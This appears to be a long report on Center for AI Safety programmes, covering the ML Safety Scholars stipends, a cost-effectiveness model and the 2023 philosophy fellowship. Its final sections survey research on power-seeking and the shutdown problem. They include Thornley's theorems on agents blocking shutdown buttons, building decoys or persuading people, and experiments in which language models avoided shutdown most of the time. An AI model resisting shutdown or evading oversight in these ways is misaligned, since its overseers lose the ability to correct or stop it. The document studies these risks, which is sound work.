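|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars, summer 2022 | 30 to 40 | $4,500 |
| Intro to ML Safety, autumn 2022 | At least 5 | $1,000, only for people eligible to work in the US |
| Intro to ML Safety, spring 2023 | At least 5 | $500 |
| Intro to ML Safety, summer 2023 | 5 to 10 | $500, for eligible students |

Participants worked through the course material on their own, then met weekly to discuss it. This time every group had a leader. For the autumn round, the Center for AI Safety offered facilitators about $30 an hour and required a strong background in both deep learning and AI safety. This addressed the trouble with the breakout rooms. The spring 2023 round, announced in *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, also offered optional office hours alongside the weekly hour of discussion.

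At five hours a week, the $500 stipend came to $12.50 an hour, about the same rate scholars had earned in 2022 for a 40-hour week. CAIS could now pay nine people for what one had cost before, and people with jobs could take part. The roughly 100 people CAIS counted in the 2023 cohorts included researchers and industry engineers, so they were closer to the intended audience.

CAIS does not seem to have published a retrospective like Woodside's for these cohorts. There are no public figures for how many people applied, finished or changed their plans, so it is unclear whether the share of students who finished the shorter format was higher or lower than the 60% who graduated in 2022.

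### How the July 2023 model worked

Without data on careers, CAIS relied on the models it published in July 2023, including *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, working in the present and at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less. For example, CAIS considered research on Trojans ten times as relevant, so a year of it by the same scientist would be worth 10 QARYs.

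For each participant, the model adds up a career over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

Here s is "scientist-equivalence", the value of an hour of the person's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's, and a is ability. The other factors can change from year to year: h is the amount of research the person does, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d the discount for work done later, and k the probability that the person is still in AI. The model makes this calculation with and without the programme. The difference is the programme's benefit, and dividing that by the cost in millions of dollars gives its cost-effectiveness.

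Suppose, for example, that a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, from year 2 to year 60. The programme would lead them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. All other factors are set to 1. Each student is then worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and 0 without it. The ten students together add 11.6 QARYs for $0.2 million, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

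The model for ML Safety Scholars, which had a budget of $330,000, starts from the same assumptions about each student and replaces them in stages with more realistic ones.

| Factors included so far | Benefit (QARYs) | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 64 | 190 |
| Chances of a research career, and the kind of job | 90 | 270 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 |
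| Productivity, staying in AI, and time discount | 6.4 | 19 |

The starting figure of 64 is 1.16 QARYs for each of about 55 students. The next stage replaces the flat 2% chance of becoming a scientist with a probability for each step along the way: pursuing safety seriously, perhaps getting into a leading PhD programme, and then finding a job at a strong research institution. It also weights jobs differently, counting a scientist as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. These changes raise the benefit to 90.

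In the model, the average scholar's ability is about 0.9 times the average for the research community, which slightly lowers the total. The increase to 340 therefore comes from relevance. In the fuller model, some students move to topics that CAIS valued much more highly than adversarial robustness, the most relevant topic anyone worked on in the simple example.

The last stage divides the benefit by about 50. This is partly because some people leave AI and young researchers are less productive, but the discount on future work has an especially large effect. In the model, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today. A year of work that begins in eight years, roughly when a student halfway through a degree might finish a PhD, is therefore worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17 of a year today. Even an endless career starting now would be worth only about five years of work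 done today. In the simple example, this discount alone would cut the 11.6 QARYs to about 0.6.

### How the scholars programme compared

The final result, 19 QARYs per $1 million, was poor beside most of the alternatives in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a 10-day programme and scholarship for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
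| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: a PhD student works on Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a scientist works on Trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

ML Safety Scholars scored low in the model mainly because of the relevance factor. CAIS assumed that the programme had relatively little effect on what its students would later work on. University groups scored better because they reached more people for the money, including PhD students who would soon be doing research. The stipends, which went to undergraduates who already had a research opportunity in ML safety, scored well on every factor.

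The programmes in that last comparison do not entirely compete with each other. Woodside had kept the scholars' pay fairly low because students who could already do research had better things to do than take the programme. A student might need a course like this one before anyone would offer them a research place, and some of the stipend's value would then be due to the earlier teaching. The model cannot show this because it leaves out interactions between programmes, which is one of its listed limitations.

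The baselines also depend on a generous assumption. When a reader of the model asked how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years, Oliver Zhang of CAIS confirmed that the figure came from multiplying two factors of ten. The model assumes that the topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness and that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher. Discounting and productivity reduce the resulting 100 to 84. The scholars, by contrast, had an average ability of 0.9. If the grant went to a scientist of average ability, it would yield 8.4 QARYs for $500,000, or about 17 per $1 million, slightly less than ML Safety Scholars. The programme is therefore less cost-effective than direct funding only if a funder can reliably find exceptional scientists who would otherwise be doing something irrelevant.

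According to an explanation in the comments, the PhD student's work counts for a tenth of a scientist's, at about half of peak productivity, over five years, with each year discounted more than the last. Zhang defended the tenfold gap between a scientist and a new PhD on the grounds that few graduates become scientists and that those who do are cited much more often.

### How far to trust the estimates

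CAIS presented the model as a way to start a discussion. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of its inputs as "first-pass guesses". People familiar with the programmes supplied these after brief thought, and the modellers then adjusted them for consistency and for differences of opinion with CAIS staff. The model counts only technical research, so a graduate who went into government would add nothing to the estimate. CAIS meant the results to support decisions without settling them, and did not think a programme with a low score was necessarily a bad one to run.

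The 20% discount rate is open to dispute. CAIS reasoned that a new research field often grows exponentially, so a person who joins when it has three members can influence it far more than one who joins when it has 300. CAIS considered even 30% plausible. Someone who thinks that the most useful safety research will need more advanced models would choose a much lower rate, or even value later work more than earlier work. CAIS answered that the language models of 2023 already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, so research on them would probably still apply to their successors. The choice of rate greatly changes the absolute figures, but it affects most of the student programmes similarly, because most of their participants would start research at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

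Relevance matters more for the verdict on ML Safety Scholars. In the model's tests, two reasonable views about the relevance of different topics could produce results a thousand times apart, while large changes to costs or job prospects moved the results by less than a factor of about three. The assumption that most lowered the programme's estimated impact was that it barely changed its students' later research, which the missing follow-up survey could have checked. Seventy per cent of graduates had said they now saw AI safety as more important. This need not contradict the model, since a student can come to care about a problem and still take a job elsewhere, but neither the 70 per cent figure nor the model's assumption is based on observing what students did.

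Two readers could not easily tell where the numbers came from. One asked how CAIS had estimated differences in ability, and which main inputs came from surveys and which from CAIS's own views. Another looked in the published code for the tenfold ability of the baseline scientist and found that every ability setting was equal to one. No one appears to have answered either reader in the discussion.

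The first of these readers also wanted to know whether the results had changed which programs CAIS ran. CAIS had discontinued ML Safety Scholars before it published the model. CAIS expected the eight-week course to be more cost-effective, but the model includes no estimate for that course.

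## The 2023 fellowship for academic philosophers

In 2023 CAIS paid twelve academic philosophers to work on questions like what "goal" and "power-seeking" mean when people apply these words to machines. The technical course left out most questions of this kind because it excluded research areas without experimental work. A fellow could receive $80,000 for seven months, while a participant in that year's eight-week technical course received $500.

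### Why CAIS wanted philosophers

*About Us*, which Center for AI Safety staff wrote for the fellowship's website, described the concepts of AI safety as "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", like those of most new fields, and argued that philosophers were particularly suited to clarifying them. It named Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who had already helped to develop the field.

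The Center for AI Safety divided the work into three steps: finding a confused idea in the safety literature, analysing it with the help of existing philosophy, and publishing the result so that researchers and decision-makers could better judge which dangers were most urgent. Instrumental convergence, for example, needs this analysis because it could mean that every agent would seek resources and survival whatever its goal, that most would, or only that each would have some reason to. These versions justify different amounts of worry, and an engineer deciding whether to train a model to avoid gaining power would want to know which is true.

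The last step is the least certain, because a careful analysis redirects technical research only if technical researchers read it, and most of them probably don't follow philosophy journals.

### Terms, topics and readers' comments

CAIS advertised the fellowship on PhilJobs, a job site for philosophers, on 23 August 2022 in a listing titled *Research Fellow*. The fellowship offered eight full-time places in San Francisco from 9 January to 4 August 2023. Fellows would get a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing, and CAIS would pay for travel, student fees, and daily lunch and dinner. Applicants had to hold a philosophy PhD or be studying for one, but needed no experience of machine learning or AI safety. CAIS encouraged professors to apply. It moved the deadline to 7 October to suit the philosophy job market and planned a visiting weekend in November for selected candidates.

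The advertisement suggested four areas of research:

- Moral decision-making: whether AI should follow human values, human intentions or social processes, and how it could allow for several people's interests and for uncertainty about what is right.
- Risks, dynamics and strategies: how advanced AI could pose an existential risk, what might shape its behaviour, and what people could do about it.
- Tensions in design: for example, whether competition would undermine AI systems that are altruistic or avoid power.
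- Criticism of existing literature: whether the usual concepts and arguments about existential risk from AI have serious flaws, and whether researchers have overlooked any risks.

With the last of these, CAIS offered to pay people to criticize the case for its own work. Some fellows seem to have done so, judging by titles such as *There Are No Coherence Theorems* and *Instrumental Convergence?*, which both question arguments that safety researchers often use.

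*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) presented the programme to the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 September. One reader was sorry that it was closed to undergraduates, master's students and talented people who had never studied philosophy formally. CAIS replied that it mainly wanted people at PhD level but would consider an undergraduate with significant research experience. It chose nobody below PhD student level. That fits another of its aims, to encourage work on AI safety within academic philosophy. People who already have university posts are better placed to teach the subject, organise conferences and edit journals.

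A PhD student who was interested but unsure about taking seven months away from a degree asked whether fellows could continue their own research. CAIS answered that they could do so during working hours if the research fitted the programme, and otherwise only in their free time. It also hoped to run the fellowship again the next year if all went well, but its next fellowship of similar size came in 2026 and was for other disciplines.

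Another reader asked whether CAIS had seen a list of alignment problems for philosophers, which might give the fellows more topics. The reader's first choice was metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. CAIS promised to look at the list, but none of the fellows' profiles mentions metaphilosophy.

### The fellows

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took twelve fellows instead of eight. It gave each of them a profile page titled with the fellow's name, such as *Elliott Thornley*, and the table is based on these profiles.

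| Fellow | Post at the time | Subject at CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Barrington | PhD student, University of Michigan | Training absolute constraints into AI agents |
| William (Bill) D'Alessandro | Postdoctoral fellow, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy | AI safety and moral philosophy |
| Dmitri Gallow | Senior research fellow, Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, Australian Catholic University | Instrumental convergence |
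| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | Ethics and safety of agents built on language models |
| Jacqueline Harding | PhD student, Stanford University | Interpreting the internals of AI models |
| Frank Hong | PhD from the University of Southern California, about to start a postdoctoral post in Hong Kong | Moral claims of AI systems that could benefit more than humans do |
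| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark | AI wellbeing; conflict between AI systems |
| Nicholas Laskowski | Assistant professor, University of Maryland | Honest AI |
| Harry Lloyd | PhD student, Yale University | Moral uncertainty and machine ethics |
| Robert Long | Recent PhD, New York University | Possible sentience of AI |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | Regulation, research ethics and alignment |
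| Elliott Thornley | Postdoctoral fellow, University of Oxford | Coherence and corrigibility |

Corrigibility, Thornley's second subject, is an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Four of the twelve fellows were already professors, although the announcement had emphasized students and postdoctoral researchers.

### Seven months in San Francisco

Fellows worked on their own projects and attended seminars, reading groups and guest lectures. Nine of the 13 guest speakers came from philosophy and ethics: Peter Railton (Michigan), Hilary Greaves (Oxford), Shelly Kagan, L.A. Paul and Wendell Wallach (all Yale), Vincent Müller (Erlangen-Nuremberg), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (Duke), Lara Buchak (Princeton) and Johann Frick (Berkeley). The other four were machine-learning researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah (both DeepMind), David Krueger (Cambridge) and Jacob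 Steinhardt (Berkeley), who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

The first draft, by Thornley, appeared on 20 February, six weeks after the planned start. Around the middle of the programme, fellows posted more drafts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, to get comments before submitting the papers to journals. The site's readers were also the people the work was supposed to help. The drafts were posted under the title *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (D'Alessandro, 2023), part of a longer paper, appeared on 27 May. Kirk-Giannini posted a draft written with Goldstein, and *Instrumental Convergence?* (Gallow, 2023) followed on 14 June.

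Some fellows also wrote for the public. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued in the *Boston Globe* that both the present and the future of AI were worrying, and Sharadin wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers should not publicly release most AI research.

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that recommended a grant of $1,433,000. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the award to February 2023. The grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness and for prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so the total is not the cost of the fellowship alone. Twelve fellows at the advertised $80,000 each would have received $960,000, about two thirds of the grant. They may have received less, because at least one, Laskowski, stayed for six months instead of seven.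 Meals, travel and staff would have added to the cost.

### Papers, workshops and books

CAIS has published three counts of what the fellows produced: one on the fellowship's page, one in the year-end newsletter *AISN #28*, and one in its call for the 2026 fellowship.

| Date of count | Papers | Other results listed |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2023 | 18 | $50,000 for a workshop; other workshops; a special issue of a journal |
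| End of 2023 | 21 | Three workshops at leading philosophy conferences; two books; opinion articles; the special issue, with over 30 submissions |
| 2026 | More than 25 | Several workshops; the special issue; one forthcoming book |

The date of the first count is approximate, because the latest news on the page is from 24 October 2023 but CAIS may have written the figure earlier. CAIS described all 18 papers as "soon to be published", so the count was of work that no journal had yet printed. The page's news list names 13 papers, of which nine were drafts and four had been accepted by journals. Peter Park was the lead author of one of the drafts, a survey of deception by AI, and his co-authors included Goldstein and CAIS staff. CAIS also listed the survey in its newsletter as part of its own research, so adding the fellowship's total to the organisation's other totals could count the survey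 twice.

The fellows received the $50,000 for a workshop to bring technical and conceptual safety researchers together, the most direct attempt to get philosophical work to engineers. Sharadin set up another, the AI Impacts Workshop at the University of Hong Kong, planned for 14 and 15 March 2024. It was on benchmarking, which is also a large part of CAIS's technical research. Fellows also spoke at other people's events. At the AI&Humanity Lab's *AI Agency and Wellbeing Workshop* in November 2023, Kirk-Giannini asked whether agents built on language models might be conscious.

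Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited the special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, an established general journal. CAIS announced the call for papers on 20 June 2023, with a deadline of 1 November. The special issue appears to be issue 7 of volume 182, dated July 2025. The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 items in that issue, many of them on AI safety.

The journal accepted *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the finished version of D'Alessandro's midpoint draft, on 25 May 2024, almost a year after the draft appeared on the forum. The article went online in June 2024 and appeared in the July 2025 issue. Two years from draft to issue is a long time for an organisation that wanted safety research quickly. Posting drafts partly solved this problem, since anyone could read the argument in 2023.

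The director of CAIS and one of the fellows edited the issue, so a fellow's article in it is weaker evidence of outside recognition than Harding's article in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. But the editors included critics. David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, by Herman Cappelen and co-authors, argues that under certain assumptions some safety measures could increase existential risk.

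At the end of 2023, CAIS said the fellows had started two books. The 2026 call mentions only one, "upcoming" with Oxford University Press, and gives neither its title nor its authors. It is safest to treat that book as announced but not yet published, and the other as unaccounted for.

### Where the fellows went

At least nine of the twelve kept working on AI after the fellowship. Goldstein changed direction most clearly. Forethought, a research organisation where he is a visiting scholar, says in its profile *Simon Goldstein* that his main subject before AI was philosophical logic. He is now an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong and studies the economic and legal institutions that a future with advanced AI would need.

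The list in the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* shows that Thornley had mostly published on population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. He has since moved to MIT, where he mainly studies how to ensure that powerful AI agents never resist shutdown, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*.

D'Alessandro is an assistant professor at William & Mary, in Virginia, and his profile, *William D'Alessandro*, lists the risks of future AI among his interests. Laskowski is still at Maryland, according to *Nick Laskowski*, a page from the MINT Lab at the Australian National University. He has worked on artificial conscience and wrote a book chapter, "Honest AI", which is listed in the lab's *All Updates*. Gallow is also a MINT Lab affiliate. The Dianoia Institute, which employed him in 2023, has closed. The lab's *J. Dimitri Gallow*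 describes a continuing interest in AI and rational choice. Harding specialises in the philosophy of AI and expects a doctorate in 2026, according to *Harding CV*. The AI&Humanity Lab in Hong Kong lists Hong as a postdoctoral fellow, but the entry may be old, since it also calls him a current fellow of CAIS.

The other two of the nine, Long and Kirk-Giannini, had been interested in AI before the fellowship. Long had been thinking about AI consciousness since his PhD, according to Roots of Progress' *Robert Long*. He now researches the welfare of AI systems at Eleos AI, which he discussed in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Kirk-Giannini had turned part of his research towards AI and other new technologies in graduate school, according to Rutgers University.

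The nine do not include Barrington, Sharadin or Lloyd, though Sharadin and Lloyd were still active in the field in 2024. Sharadin held his workshop that March, and *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining* (Lloyd 2024) appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in November.

Nine out of twelve is a high proportion, but the fellowship was not the only cause. People willing to spend seven months studying AI safety in San Francisco were probably already curious about it. OpenAI also released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after applications had closed and before the fellows arrived, and many philosophers who had no contact with CAIS must have been drawn to AI by it. Comparing the fellows with shortlisted applicants who did not get a place would help to separate these causes, but CAIS does not seem to have published such a comparison.

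The fellows' joint work is better evidence of influence. In June 2023 Harding, D'Alessandro, Laskowski and Long, who came from four different universities, published a paper on why language models cannot replace people as research participants. Some fellows were still publishing together in 2025. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should cover all efforts to prevent harm from AI. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini published a survey in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) of the areas of safety research where philosophers could contribute most. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote more together during the fellowship than any other pair, but both had taken their doctorates at Rutgers, so they may have known each other already.

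## The philosophers' work on power-seeking and shutdown

Four of the fellows worked on parts of a well-known argument for fearing advanced AI. According to this argument, a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximising something. Whatever that is, the AI will get more of it by surviving and gaining power, so it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off. Elliott Thornley questioned the reason for expecting an AI to act like a maximiser. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin examined the step from having a goal to seeking survival and power. Thornley and Simon Goldstein each proposed a kind of agent that would let people turn it off.

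### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices fit this pattern exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. Thornley's argument concerns one of these conditions, completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

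Writers on AI safety often claim that an agent that breaks such conditions will pay for it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley set out their reasoning like this:

1. Coherence theorems show that any agent whose choices do not fit expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
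3. Therefore, the choices of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit expected utility.

Thornley rejected the first premise. He examined the theorems people cite for it and found that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they limit an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.

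The remaining type of argument is the money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent of money. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the agent's lost wedding album. If the agent accepts, the trader offers the egg back for the album and one dollar. The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but has no preference between the album and either of these. This is called a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because an agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would prefer whichever one came with an extra dollar. Because of the gap, the agent can accept both trades without going against a preference, and it ends up with the egg and one dollar less.

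Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent can still swap the egg for the album. When the trader offers the egg back for a dollar, the agent refuses, because paying a dollar for the egg is worse than having kept it in the first place. The agent avoids the sure loss, and its preferences are still incomplete. Thornley also proved that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), it knows which trades are coming, and it can think ahead.

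A footnote to *There are no coherence theorems* discusses a rule that works less well, John Wentworth's earlier suggestion that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Such an agent would keep its egg in the example above. But if the trader offered the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent would refuse the first trade and miss a free dollar.

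The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended completeness with a stronger money pump. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, so the agent may not consider an egg it has already given up. Thornley replied that even if this is true of rational choice, the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do. A system that avoids losses by remembering its earlier options has a good reason to keep doing so.

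One critic in the comments under *There are no coherence theorems* offered a small theorem as a counterexample. It showed that an agent nobody can money-pump will not have circular preferences. Thornley pointed out that this does not establish completeness. The critic agreed that no theorem met Thornley's definition, but found the definition odd and said that others had already noticed the weakness. Like Thornley, the critic thought that nobody could argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, and that a separate reason was needed to expect AI to pursue goals, though the critic believed there were plausible ones.

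Under this rule, an agent that has swapped the egg for the album will always refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as an agent that valued the album more would. Someone who saw only its later choices might take it for an ordinary maximiser. This does not support the coherence argument, because nothing forced the agent to rank the egg and the album in the first place, but it suggests that incomplete preferences could be hard to detect in a system that has been running for a long time.

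### Would almost any goal lead an AI to seek power?

Even if an AI does maximise something, it might not be dangerous. The argument that it would be relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal would seek some of the same means. Nick Bostrom's list of these means includes self-preservation, keeping one's present desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources. He argued that because most goals would give a superintelligent AI reason to pursue them, building one would by default lead to an existential catastrophe.

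Gallow tested this reasoning with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*, the published version of his 2023 draft. If we know nothing about what an AI will want, we can treat the strength of its desire for each possible outcome as a random draw and ask what a rational agent with those desires would probably choose. If the agent has three options and each leads to one certain outcome, each option has a one-in-three chance of being best. Agents don't converge on any one option in this simple case, so any bias must come from how the options are structured.

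Gallow found three biases, one of which is towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose two options each lead to a known outcome, and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the desires for all four outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve, the coin toss is the best option about 30% of the time, and each of the others about 35%. The coin toss is the best option less often because its value is the average of two draws, which is less likely to be extreme than a single draw.

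Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. An agent that expects to choose between two outcomes tomorrow will get the one it now prefers if its desires stay the same. If someone replaces them with a new random set, it has an even chance of choosing the other outcome.

The remaining bias is towards options that leave more choices for later. If one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice between two, the best of the three outcomes is behind the second door two times out of three. Staying switched on often keeps choices open, so this bias somewhat supports the worry about shutdown. But Gallow found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

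Gallow's random draw of goals represents ignorance about which goals an AI system will have. It supports only limited conclusions about real systems, because developers do not pick goals at random. They train AI systems on jobs, many of which take time and resources, so real systems might value survival more than Gallow's random agents do. They also train systems to follow instructions, which might make the systems value survival less.

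Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raised a different difficulty. Bostrom's argument relies on the claim that certain actions promote a goal, so it needs an account of what promotion is. An action promotes a goal on a probabilistic account if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and on a fit-based account if it brings the world closer to matching the goal. Sharadin argued that neither account supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence. Whether an AI's survival promotes its goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. For example, an AI whose goal is to cure a disease makes a cure more likely by staying on than by shutting down and leaving nobody to do the work, but if its makers want to replace it with a better model, staying on may make the cure less likely.

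Later papers have questioned even the biases that Gallow accepted. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it does not fail in this way. The argument is about what rationality requires, and an AI might still protect its goals because training had made it do so.

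Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a more mathematical version of the thesis in 2021. They proved that, for most ways of rearranging the values an agent places on outcomes, the agent's best plan is to keep its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes three objections. First, the result concerns avoiding shutdown, which is different from pursuing a goal in a way that causes a catastrophe. Second, feasible technical fixes might remove the threat. Third, what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of what it will do with the values it has.

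Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind reached a related result about trained agents. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of values that would have produced the best behaviour in training, however those values rank situations it has never met. On this assumption, agents will often avoid shutdown in new situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objected that models learn general features of situations as well as individual cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one before. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to respect requests to stop will probably do so in unfamiliar settings.

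Thorstad also thinks that the informal argument for convergence does not account for the danger it is supposed to explain. An AI may have many goals, some of which could conflict with its survival, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them. Predicting that an AI would resist shutdown even when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe requires assuming that it cares little about anything the catastrophe would destroy. That assumption might be defensible, but it does not follow from the usefulness of staying switched on.

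### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looked at one kind of power-seeking in detail. He asked whether anyone could design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Today's game-playing programs meet the first two requirements because they do not know about the button and could not interfere with it. Thornley was concerned with agents that do know about it and could interfere.

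In one example, an agent wants to discover as many facts as possible. It expects to finish with 10 facts if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. Each of its three possible actions leads to a different chance that the button gets pressed. Each row of the table shows one branch of the decision tree.

| Action | Pressed: 4 facts | Not pressed: 10 facts | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
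| Try to block the button | 10% | 90% | 9.4 |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 50% | 7.0 |
| Try to get it pressed | 90% | 10% | 4.6 |

An ordinary maximiser will block the shutdown button. If shutdown led to 12 facts instead of 4, the agent would try to get the button pressed. It has a reason to interfere unless it values the two outcomes exactly equally.

Thornley's First Theorem extends this to many agents that do not maximise expected utility. An agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will reliably try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly. The theorem has six conditions, most of them modest, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of a better result. The condition most open to challenge is that the agent does not mind the act of trying to interfere with the button, apart from its effects.

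The Second Theorem shows that an agent will rarely lack a preference about the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent may have a short or a long life and may discover from zero to five facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If its preferences are also complete, transitive and independent of what else is on offer, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want a shorter or longer life.

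Under the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to influence whether shutdown happens later. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would give up today's 50, and use all the resources they would have taken, to delay a shutdown that would otherwise come before tomorrow's discoveries. The time and effort that interfering takes may therefore not deter a patient agent. Patience also makes an agent useful, so designers cannot simply remove it.

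An agent that doesn't interfere with the shutdown button must violate at least one of the conditions. The obvious way to build one is to train it to dislike interfering, but Thornley thought this could be only part of the solution. If developers punished an agent for blocking the button, it might instead make a decoy button, persuade people not to press the real one, or enlist another agent to block it. Developers could punish these behaviors too, but they could not be sure whether the agent had learned a general aversion to interfering or only to avoid the specific behaviors they had punished. Even an agent with a general aversion might interfere if it saw an unusually good opportunity.

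Thorstad objected that the First Theorem omits the most important event, a person asking the agent to stop. He compared the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to, because the order changes its preference. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down would give an AI evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, which could make shutdown the better option by its own standards. If the AI cared at all about respecting people's wishes, it would also mind having ignored the request. *The shutdown problem* argues that it would be hard to create an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do so is very different from one that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

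Other researchers have built this kind of concern for people into their models. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a person sends an AI a shutdown instruction along with preferences about its tasks, and the AI aims to satisfy human preferences as far as it can. Thornley wanted a safeguard that would still work if an AI had no such aim. How much the theorems matter therefore depends largely on how badly training might fail, which neither the theorems nor Thorstad's objections can show.

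Experiments on existing models give mixed evidence. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. After an instruction to allow shutdown, this fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in the three models it tested when the instructions also explained how to comply. The models may have been trying to finish their task more than to survive. These models are no longer among the most capable, and none of them could have caused serious harm in the experiment.

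### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley's own solution draws on his work on coherence. The Second Theorem assumes that agents have complete preferences, but if capable agents do not need them, designers can build agents without them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposed training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is roughly the whole life of an agent, from when it starts to when it shuts down. A POST agent prefers better lives to worse ones of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

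Thornley compared this to choosing ice cream. A person may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. These preferences are ordinary, but no single set of scores can represent them. Thornley acknowledged a limit to the analogy. If someone put raisins in his mint ice cream, he would prefer the pistachio, but no change, however large, should give a POST agent a preference between a short life and a long one.

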